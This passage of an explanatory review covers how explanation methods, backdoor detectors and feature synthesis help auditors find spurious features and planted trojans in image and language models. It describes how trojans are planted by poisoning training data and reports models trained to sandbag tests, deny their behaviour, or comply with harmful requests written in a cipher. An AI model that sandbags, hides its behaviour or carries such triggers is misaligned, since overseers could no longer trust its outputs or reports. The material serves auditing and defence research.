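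To find out, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the person with a second neural network, here called the detector, which takes an explanation as input and labels it "flawed" or "clean". They used two collections of simple computer-generated images: dSprites, which has flat shapes such as hearts and ovals, and 3dshapes, which has solid objects in a coloured room. The models classified the shapes. Into one class of shape, the researchers planted a small square in the top-left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or random noise over the whole image. They then followed these steps for each feature:

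1. Train 100 flawed and 100 clean models, all from different starting weights.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and label each explanation by the kind of model it came from.
3. Train the detector on these labelled explanations.
4. Test the detector on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The *Explainer Divergence Score* (EDS) is the share of test explanations that the detector labels correctly, so 0.5 is chance. Because the test models are new, the detector can't succeed by memorising the quirks of particular starting weights. CCM, the 2022 similarity measure for images without the feature, was hard to interpret because its scores might have reflected those quirks.

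### What the score measures

Let $P$ be the distribution of explanations from flawed models and $Q$ the distribution from clean ones. Cardozo and colleagues show that the detector's average loss, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P, Q) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss from a detector whose probabilities are not quite right. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

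For example, suppose a heatmap can show only a bright corner or a dark one, and the corner is bright for 80% of flawed models and 20% of clean ones. The divergence is 0.278 bits, so the best possible detector has a loss of 0.722 bits. It labels every bright corner "flawed" and is right 80% of the time.

In practice $\varepsilon$ was rarely close to zero, and a detector that is confident and wrong can have a very large loss, so the researchers report accuracy instead. High accuracy on new models shows that the explanations differ, but an accuracy of 0.5 doesn't prove that they are the same, since a better detector might find a difference that this one missed.

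The researchers tested Integrated Gradients heatmaps, a ranking of training points, and a method that extracts concepts from a model's internal activity. In each cell below, the first number is the overall score. The second is the score on only those images that lack the planted feature and belong to classes that never had it in training.

| Images and feature | Heatmap | Training-point ranking | Concepts |
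|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

Every score is above chance. On 3dshapes, the detector could classify a model as flawed or clean from a single heatmap with almost no errors, even when the image contained nothing spurious. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see no obvious sign of a fault in these heatmaps.

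A perfect heatmap would have done worse on those images. The researchers also simulated ideal heatmaps, which highlight the stripe (or the place where it is missing) when a flawed model uses it and the shape otherwise. For an image from the other class that has no stripe, the ideal heatmaps of flawed and clean models both highlight the shape, so the detector had to guess and scored 0.49. The real heatmaps' score of nearly 1.00 on such images must therefore come from something other than correctly highlighting the feature.

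The detector might, for example, be relying on the model's confidence. If learning the stripe makes a model more confident about ordinary shapes, its Integrated Gradients maps will have a larger total, because that total depends on the model's output. The detector could use this total unless the maps are rescaled. But the difference in confidence would also appear in the model's outputs, so no heatmap would be needed to detect it. Training a second detector on the outputs alone would show how much the heatmaps add.

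### A random heatmap that scores 0.996

Cardozo and colleagues also used simulated heatmaps to criticise the 2022 measures. Besides the ideal maps, they made a noisy version of them and a set that was pure noise regardless of the model.

| Simulated heatmap | EDS | K-SSD | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Noisy | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 |

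The random maps score at chance on EDS but 0.965 on K-SSD, which should be high only if a map highlights the planted feature. A high CCM is supposed to mean that a method fails, yet the ideal maps have almost as high a CCM as the random ones.

These similarities are suspiciously high, however. Adebayo and colleagues estimated the structural similarity of two random noise images at less than 0.00023, and Cardozo and colleagues got 0.996 for random heatmaps with what is nominally the same index. The index contains a small constant, $C = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. For two unrelated noise maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each with a variance of $\tfrac{1}{12}$, it reduces to roughly

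$$\frac{C}{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} + C}.$$

This is 0.005 with the correct range, $L = 1$, and 0.997 with $L = 255$, the range of an ordinary image file. The most likely explanation is that the software assumed the wrong range, which would make almost any two maps look alike. This is an inference from the numbers, but it makes the 0.996 weak evidence against CCM as Adebayo and colleagues computed it.

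Their other objection, which doesn't depend on this, is that the 2022 measures need a different notion of similarity for each type of explanation. In the simulation, ideal heatmaps had a CCM of 0.991, ideal rankings 0.500 and ideal concepts 0.000, but we can't tell from these numbers which type is best. EDS uses the same scale for all three and has a known chance level.

### Labelled examples of the same feature

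Cardozo and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting *unknown* spurious correlations, but they attribute the success to a classifier "with sufficient prior knowledge". The detector had learned from explanations of 70 models that relied on the same stripe, all labelled "flawed", although it wasn't given the stripe's location and the test images didn't have to contain the stripe.

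An engineer could build such a detector for the hospital tag only by planting the tag in dozens of models. If she knows enough to do that, she can test for the tag directly, without an explanation. EDS therefore shows that explanations contain information about whether a model relies on a feature, but an engineer who used it as a detector would be confirming a feature she already suspected.

A fair test of discovery would withhold one kind of feature entirely from the detector's training. For instance, the detector could train on models that rely on squares or stripes, then be tested on clean models and models that rely on noise. The 600 models the researchers trained for each dataset would be enough to try this. A stricter test would also change the dataset.

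Researchers have run such tests for backdoors, the triggers that an attacker plants in a model, though mostly without explanations. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flawed model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is again chance. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes a classifier that detects flawed models from their outputs on a set of specially tuned inputs. The classifier was trained on image models whose triggers changed at most 5 × 5 pixels. On models with larger triggers, such as an apple, a heart or a watermark, its AUROC was 0.97 or more for handwritten digits and 0.89 to 0.98 for small photographs. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) also reports that a detector trained on only one kind of attack succeeded across nine.

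These results make it more plausible that the detector in the EDS study could have worked from outputs alone. They don't show that a detector can recognise every kind of fault, since a heart-shaped trigger is still a fixed pattern on the image, like a small square.

Detectors often do badly on models that differ from those they were built for. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a research programme in which teams submitted backdoor detectors over several rounds, each with its own set of models. The evaluators took image detectors from three rounds and tested them on models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors did poorly on these models, despite doing well in their own round. Another team's later detectors did better on models from other rounds, so practice on more kinds of model may have helped.

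A stricter test withholds backdoors from training. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a small network's weights, such as whether it had dead neurons. The networks used in training had ten deliberate oddities but no backdoors. When the language model was tested on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.93 for a standard backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four types, two of them designed to be hard to detect from the weights. The AUROC of the best hand-made statistic ranged from 0.45 to 0.93 depending on the type of backdoor, while the language model's stayed between 0.74 and 0.89.

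The method did transfer to something new, but the result has limits. One of the training oddities, a network dominated by a single input token, resembles a backdoor. The networks also had only about 2,000 parameters. The method flagged 20% of the clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of the backdoored ones. At those rates, if one network in ten were backdoored, only 34% of the networks it flagged would actually have a backdoor.

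*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) is an early method that doesn't need flawed models to learn from. It generates heatmaps for each output class of a single model and measures how sparse, smooth and persistent they are. If one class stands out from the rest, the method flags it as the attacker's target. The user doesn't have to know the trigger, but the researchers chose the three properties after observing how heatmaps of backdoored models differ from those of clean ones. A spurious feature spread over several classes might not make any one class stand out.

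### Comparison with normal models only

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) studies a situation closer to an auditor's, because its method doesn't learn from labelled examples of the fault. Denain and Steinhardt call a model anomalous if it differs from a reference set of normal models, and test whether its explanations differ too. They tested five explanation methods on 12 reference models and 24 anomalous ones that covered seven types of anomaly, all ResNet-50 networks.

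The reference set provides the baseline that CCM lacked. An auditor can compare explanations across the 66 pairs of its 12 normal models to see how much they vary, then check whether a new model's explanations fall outside that variation.

The explanations revealed stark anomalies, such as shape bias, where a model relies unusually heavily on the outlines of objects. They also revealed adversarial training, in which researchers train a model on images altered to fool it. The methods were less effective at revealing subtler anomalies, such as models trained on incomplete data.

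The likely reason is that some anomalies affect more of a model's behaviour than others. Shape bias and adversarial training change how a model processes nearly every photograph, so almost any explanation can show the difference. If the training data lacked a few kinds of image, the model may process everything else normally, and the small change can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. If a hospital tag affects a model only when the tag is present, its effect could be just as hard to notice from explanations of untagged X-rays.

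Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the explanations could be used to identify the inputs that cause the anomalous behaviour, such as images containing a backdoor trigger. The methods generally failed, even though the researchers' test set included such inputs, which an auditor may not have.

In the EDS study, the near-perfect heatmap scores on 3dshapes came from a detector that had 70 labelled examples of the fault it was looking for, whereas Denain and Steinhardt's auditor has only normal models. The tasks also differ greatly, since a ResNet-50 is a much larger network than simple shapes require. These differences may explain why the results seem to conflict. Together, the two studies suggest that explanations often contain traces of a fault, but that subtle traces are much harder to find without examples of the fault.

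Comparing a model with a reference set can miss a flaw that the reference models share. If the engineer trains 12 comparison models on the hospital's own X-rays, they will probably all learn the tag, and the flawed model will look normal. She needs models trained on data without the tag, which is hard to arrange if she doesn't know the tag is the problem. An unusual model also isn't necessarily flawed. A model with a strong shape bias is anomalous by this definition, but its users may want it to rely on an animal's shape.

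### Noticing, locating and naming

These experiments test different achievements, and success at one doesn't guarantee the next:

- **Noticing** means recognising that something about the model is odd. EDS measures this, as does Denain and Steinhardt's comparison with normal models.
- **Locating** means finding the inputs responsible, such as the tagged X-rays. Denain and Steinhardt's second test measures this.
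- **Naming** means identifying the feature, such as the tag. Discovery requires this.

An engineer who only notices that a model has a fault knows not to trust it, but doesn't know what to fix. If she can find the X-rays responsible for the fault, she can compare them and look for what they have in common.

Locating rare inputs takes a very accurate method. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays have a tag, and a method ranks all of them by how odd their explanations look, with an AUROC of 0.9. On average, a tagged X-ray will still rank below 10% of the 9,900 untagged ones, or 990 X-rays. An engineer going down the list might give up well before she sees enough tags to notice a pattern.

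Some newer methods for language models are designed to name the fault directly, and their test results depend on what researchers withhold from training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models to each bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes a model output its own hidden topic. On 100 new topics, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. The averages were 4.66 and 4.58 when the code was replaced by an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from training. But an adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

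Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter on a wider range of hidden behaviours. With Qwen3-14B and seven categories of behaviour, the adapter correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours from those categories. It described only about 10% correctly on a separate set of models with other kinds of behaviour, and training on more than five categories didn't raise that figure. The models in the second set had also been trained to deny their behaviour, so the drop may not be due entirely to unfamiliar categories. Larger models did better, but the comparison shows that a test can greatly overstate a method's performance if it withholds only individual examples and not whole categories.

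In the same study, the adapter sometimes detected a problem without fully identifying it. Two models from an earlier experiment had learned to underperform deliberately on certain tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses claimed some such behaviour, against 15.8% for comparison models that didn't have it. This difference is a warning sign, but the adapter never described the specific behaviour. Other models complied with harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. The adapter often reported the compliance but never mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would learn what the models did wrong but not what triggered it.

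A description can also be false. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a model had none of the behaviours from the adapter's training set, the adapter tended to make it report some of them anyway. An auditor would then be told of a specific fault that doesn't exist, although she could at least test for it.

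## Hidden triggers in an image classifier

An auditor who knows that a network has a backdoor still has to find out what triggers it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether explanations help people do this. They planted twelve *trojans* in an image classifier. Each trojan associates a trigger, such as a smiley emoji, with a wrong output, such as "bullfrog".

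The classifier was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The researchers altered a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes over the data. Its accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trigger | How the researchers planted it | Example | Success rate | Range for the type |
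|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture at a random place and changed the label | Smiley emoji, "bullfrog" | 95.8% | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | Redrew the whole image in the style of another picture | Jaguar, "vizsla" (a dog breed) | 98.1% | 82.0–100% |
| Natural object | Changed the label of photographs that already showed the object | Fork, "cicada" | 30.8% | 30.8–42.8% |

The success rate measures how often the trigger produces the planted label on validation images. Half of the patch and style triggers work on any photograph, while the other half work on only one class. For example, a strawberry makes the classifier label a red wolf as a goose. To keep such a trigger specific to one class, the researchers also added it to images of other classes without changing their labels.

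### When the trigger is missing from the user's data

An attribution map can highlight the smiley trigger only if the input image contains it. If none of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs contains the smiley, a user could draw maps for all of them and never see the trigger, however accurate the attribution method.

This limit matters less when the user has the training data. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, or roughly 1,300 per class, and Casper and colleagues altered 1 in 3,000 to plant a patch. If that rate applies to each trigger separately, about 430 images with a smiley are labeled "bullfrog", alongside some 1,300 real bullfrogs. Anyone who opened that folder would notice the smileys without a model explanation. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) automate part of such a search by tracing a prediction to regions of particular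 training images. They report that this reveals patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution misses. An auditor who has only the trained network can't inspect the training images or trace predictions to them.

The natural objects are less well hidden. The researchers relabelled about 1 in 1,500 photographs for each object. At that rate, the validation set would contain about 33 photographs with a clear fork, and the network would label about ten of them "cicada". The set has only 50 real cicadas, so a user who looked at every photograph the network labelled "cicada" would have a good chance of noticing the forks.

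### Sixteen attribution methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues also tested attribution under ideal conditions, on photographs that contained a trigger. They ran 16 methods on 100 photographs with patches, using the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19, with the same patch trojans. They scored each attribution map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they scored a simple edge detector, which traces outlines in the photograph and does not use the network.

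Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Five other methods, including gradient maps and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better.

Scoring against the mask favors maps that fill the whole patch. A map that highlights exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else has a correlation of only 0.48, although it would show a user where the patch is. Because occlusion works block by block, its maps may fit a square mask unusually well. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly for small features, large features and sets of features. But the edge detector also fills the patch poorly, so the scoring rule doesn't obviously explain why so many methods failed to outscore the edge detector.

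### Constructing an input that sets off the fault

*Feature synthesis* needs no photograph with the trigger, because it constructs an input that makes the network produce a chosen output. One of the simplest versions, the adversarial patch, works like this:

1. Choose a target class, such as "bullfrog", and start with a patch of random pixels.
2. Paste the patch into different photographs at random places.
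3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to raise the bullfrog score, and change it slightly.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the patch $\delta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,l}\big[\log p_t(x \oplus_l \delta)\big] - \lambda R(\delta),$$

where $p_t$ is the network's probability for the target class, $x \oplus_l \delta$ is photograph $x$ with the patch at place $l$, and $R$ is a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, with weight $\lambda$.

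If the network has learned that smileys mean "bullfrog", the patch may come to look like a smiley. It may also come to look like a bullfrog, which raises the same score, or like speckle that means nothing to a person. The methods differ mainly in how they steer the search towards something recognisable. Casper and colleagues tested nine, two of them new:

- **TABOR** looks for a small, compact trigger. For the styles, the researchers let it cover the whole image.
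- **Feature visualisation** generates a picture that strongly activates one unit of the network. The researchers used either the output unit for the target class or inner units that feed into it. They built each picture either from waves (Fourier) or with a small auxiliary network (CPPN), which makes four methods.
- **Adversarial patches** follow the steps above.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries** adjust the inner activity of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the patches look more like real things. A new variant retrains the generator itself, so that it can produce many different patches.
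- **SNAFUE**, also new, takes such synthetic patches and searches 265,457 ordinary pictures for those that produce the most similar activity in the network.

SNAFUE is again limited by the data, since it can return only pictures in its collection. Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, the correct trigger appeared among the top ten pictures in only two cases.

### A thousand people choose from eight options

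The researchers divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of a different method, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at a method's ten best pictures and chose which of eight options they resembled. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, to make the choice moderately difficult. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

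The averages by type below come from the published scores for each trigger.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, output unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, output unit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
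| Feature-level adversary | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

On average, people identified the triggers no more than 50% of the time, whether they used any single method or all nine together. With the best single method, they identified natural objects 80% of the time but styles only 12% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

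Results also varied between similar methods. With the original feature-level adversaries, 98% of participants identified the fork, compared with 1% for the version with a retrained generator. For the sandwich, the figures were 99% and 100%. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which method will work, so Casper and colleagues recommend using several.

The styles are distributed features, which a small patch can't easily reproduce. That can't fully explain the poor results, because feature visualisation generates a whole picture and also failed. People shown all nine methods together chose the right style only 8% of the time, so the pictures seem to have made wrong options look more likely.

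A score above chance doesn't necessarily mean that a method found the trigger. TABOR scored 27% on style triggers, but its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the alternatives.

### What an auditor would have to do without the list

Choosing from a list is much easier than open discovery. A participant who sees a yellow blur can pick the smiley if the other seven options fit worse, but an auditor who sees the same blur has to think of the smiley herself. Some correct answers will also be lucky guesses. If a share $k$ of participants recognised the trigger and the rest guessed at random among the eight options, then $k + (1-k)/8 = 0.49$, which gives $k = 0.42$. Even that 42% would have recognised the trigger only from a list of eight.

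The researchers also gave the methods information that an auditor usually lacks. They ran the methods on the class that each trigger pointed to and, where a trigger worked on only one class, used photographs of that class. An auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes, or 999,000 ordered pairs to cover triggers that work on only one class. Each search returns pictures whether or not the network has a trojan. The survey included no clean network, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

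Another reason planted triggers may be easier to find than natural faults is that trojans tend to be particularly strong associations. Casper and colleagues say that finding them may be much easier than real debugging. Their experiments with SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 with no planted trojans give some idea of the difference. They tried to make the network label photographs of clothing as traffic-related objects, such as fire engines, by pasting in ordinary pictures. Only one of the 1,000 pictures that SNAFUE selected worked on at least half of the photographs, while the four patch trojans worked on 92% to 98%.

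However, people identified the natural objects most often even though these had the lowest success rates of the twelve triggers, so strength isn't the only factor. This may be because an image generator trained on photographs is better at drawing a sandwich than a flat green star. The answer options were also words for natural objects and pictures for the other types, so the trigger wasn't the only difference between them.

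SNAFUE was more productive when the classes were similar, and it found faults that nobody had planted. Pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make the network label it a carton, and pasting a young child into a photograph of a bicycle for two could make the network label it a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data. In other cases, the pasted pictures caused errors but it was unclear why. One set combined brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and any of these might have contributed to the error.

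### The competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the 49%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries and says the winners, Yun and colleagues, set a new record with a refined version of the retrained generator. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the report on the results, nevertheless concludes that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remains challenging.

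A side challenge came closer to open discovery. The network had four more trojans, each triggered by a natural object that was kept secret, and entrants could use any method to identify the objects. They had no list of options and only one guess per trojan. Two entries got all four triggers right, two got three, and one, which used SNAFUE, got a single trigger right. These results are better evidence of discovery than the survey, although the entrants were specialists who knew there were exactly four triggers, all natural objects. They were also free to look through the network's mistakes on ordinary photographs, where such objects can appear.

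One of the two perfect entries used a concept test. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes a version in which the user describes a concept in words instead of supplying example images, so software can test a long list of concepts and rank them by their effect on a class. For ordinary ImageNet classes, the list came from prompts asking for things commonly seen around each class, its visual parts and the broader categories it belongs to. Users can therefore discover a trigger with a method meant for confirming one, provided the trigger is on the list or they think to add it.

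In the second-placed entry, Moore and Shriver used software to describe each trigger without a list of options. They synthesised a patch for each trojan, penalised it for resembling the target class, and ran an image-captioning program on the result. The captions identified the clownfish, green star, fork and donuts. They described the smiley as a yellow object with a face, the strawberry as a piece of fruit and the sandwich as a hamburger, but missed the apple.

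None of the four style captions came close to describing its trigger. The caption for elephant skin described a plate of food with a banana, the one for wood grain described birds on a branch, and the one for jaguar described a dog standing in grass. In the jaguar case, the target class was a dog breed, so the search had probably found ordinary evidence for the class instead of the trigger, despite the penalty.

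### Newer synthesis methods

More recent methods generate realistic images and use a language model for the naming. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. A language model then reads captions of those pictures and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases. The method needs no training data, but the tests of bias discovery used datasets with well-known biases, such as the waterbirds. The 100 participants in the user study judged how similar generated pictures were to heatmaps, so they didn't have to discover anything.

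*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also tests its own conclusions. The agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes a feature, generates or edits images to test it, and revises its hypothesis. It then has another copy of the language model write descriptions of new images with and without the feature. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the agent starts again, up to ten times. The method therefore combines discovery with the add-or-remove test. In one example, the agent first concluded that a teddy bear classifier relied on educational settings, then found that the highest-scoring images showed a child interacting with the bear.

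The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, and its results improved as it revised its conclusions. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for an attribute, and lowers the score when the attribute is missing. Because this reliance is programmed rather than trained, it may be cleaner than anything a network learns from data. The kinds of reliance also mostly imitate known weaknesses of vision models, which a language model may have read about.

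The agent's findings in existing models are therefore more interesting. It reported that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues say nobody had reported either dependence before. A classroom is arguably fair evidence of a teacher, but a self-driving car also has to detect pedestrians away from crosswalks.

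These methods make naming easier and reduce the need for data that contain the feature. They don't yet overturn the result for styles, because neither team tested its method on the 2023 trojans. *InverTune* (2025) reports that it can reconstruct triggers that change a whole image in models like CLIP. But it uses the reconstruction to remove the backdoor, and a pattern that works for removal may still be meaningless to a person.

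Without planted features, it is hard to tell whether the synthesis method or the model is at fault, as with heatmaps. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images and descriptive words using only a classifier's outputs. For the class "baseball player", it found mostly the surroundings of outdoor sports and little specific to baseball. The paper notes that a poor match between its descriptions and the intended class may reflect a real bias in the classifier rather than a weakness of the method. An auditor would still have to change the surroundings in real photographs to find out.

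## Copyright tags on horse photographs and other features found by search

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photographs carry a copyright tag at the bottom, which nobody planted there as a test. The tagged photographs came from the same online picture archive. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that relied on the tag. It also presents a way to search for such features by grouping large numbers of heatmaps.

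They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and fits a linear model to the summary. The two were almost equally good at picking out horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions and repeats this down to the pixels. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where the copyright tag was.

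Lapuschkin and colleagues then ran the add-or-remove test on example images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". A few edited images aren't enough to measure how often the tag matters, but across the whole test set the classifier recognised a considerably larger share of tagged horses than untagged ones.

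### Grouping heatmaps

People first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. The researchers' grouping method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), found it again without anyone pointing it out. SpRAy works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most.
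4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few to the rest.

The fourth step uses the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. For example, if 20 of 100 heatmaps highlight the same corner and link only to each other, and the other 80 form one connected group, $L$ has two zero eigenvalues. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

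SpRAy found four groups of horse heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier. One highlighted the horse and rider, another hurdles and other riding equipment, and two the copyright tag. The network's heatmaps formed a single group. Grouping the photographs themselves didn't separate out the tagged ones, because the tag covers few pixels and the scenes vary far more. A heatmap leaves out most of what the classifier ignores, so the tag dominates it. A user might dismiss one highlighted corner as noise, but the same corner highlighted in dozens of heatmaps needs an explanation.

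SpRAy also found a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding around the photographs, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips for aeroplanes. To confirm that the network used this padding, they padded the images in other ways. The aeroplane score fell with each alternative, most of all with random noise. Still, most of the network's evidence for aeroplanes came from the aeroplanes themselves.

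This is a good example of discovery, but the method favours features with a fixed position. The tag formed two groups because shrinking portrait and landscape photographs to the same square shape puts it in different places. Suppose two heatmaps each have all their weight, 1, in a single cell. The distance between them is 0 if the cell is the same and $\sqrt{2}$ if it isn't, whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. A tag that appeared in random places would therefore not form a clear group. A coarser grid tolerates small shifts, but opposite corners still fall in different cells. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

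The classifier may also have made the search easier, because it summarises several regions of the image separately and can easily learn that something matters in a particular place. The search would probably miss a distributed feature such as the hue of a bird, because the heatmaps would highlight the bird, as they should. A person also has to look at each group and work out what its members share. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes a follow-up method, Class Artifact Compensation, which reduces a trained model's reliance on a spurious feature.

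### When the concept is the answer

A *sparse autoencoder* produces candidates that are closer to words than to places. It is a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger model. It converts that activity, a list of numbers $x$, into a list $z$ that is usually longer, and then tries to reconstruct $x$ from $z$. The training allows only a few entries of $z$ to differ from zero for any one input, for instance by minimising

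$$\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and a larger $\lambda$ forces more entries to zero. Each entry of $z$, called a feature, then often responds to a single concept, such as protests or the Byzantine Empire. To label a feature, researchers show a language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first set has in common.

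Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several large tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this matters less for discovery, because those tests gave the concept in advance. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did no better than those built directly on the language model's activity. Wu and colleagues found that simple prompting beat sparse autoencoders both at detecting a given concept and at making a model write about it. One reason is that $z$ can't contain more information about the text than the activity it came from.

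Discovery methods output concepts. Peng and colleagues' main example is a study of which concepts in news headlines predict engagement. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers found that a language model writing a couplet had a "rabbit" feature active before it began the line ending in "rabbit".

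The distinction is sound, since a method can be worse than others at detecting a named concept and still be useful for suggesting which concept to look for. The evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful in this second way is weaker. Movva is also the lead author of the headline study, and neither example tests whether a sparse autoencoder can find a spurious feature that a classifier relies on. Peng and colleagues list finding such features as a proposed use. They also acknowledge that some researchers may consider tasks with known concepts more important, and that sparse autoencoders are improving at those tasks.

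A more practical objection is that the labels are unreliable. A feature labelled "protests" may fail to activate on many headlines about protests. Peng and colleagues reply that once a researcher has the label, she no longer needs the feature, because she can mark every headline for protests directly and test whether the concept predicts engagement. This catches false candidates, but it can't recover a good one with a bad label. If a feature that responds to headlines in capital letters gets the label "cats", the researcher will find that cats don't predict engagement and won't know to test capital letters.

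### From 625 patterns to nine

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method for text classifiers, combines the search and the tests in one procedure. The language model GPT-4o wrote the candidate rules from a sample of 5,000 MNLI sentence pairs. One rule, for instance, checks whether the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. Most of the patterns didn't survive:

| Stage | Patterns left |
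|---|---|
| Propose patterns | 625 |
| Merge those with nearly the same description | 395 |
| Repair or drop rules that don't match their description | 301 |
| Merge those that are similar and apply to the same examples | 172 |
| Test for correlation with a label and keep the best ten | 10 |
| Rewrite examples to test reliance | 9 for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa |

With 172 patterns and three labels, the correlation stage involves 516 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would pass by chance even if no pattern had anything to do with any label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ at which

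$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{i}{m},$$

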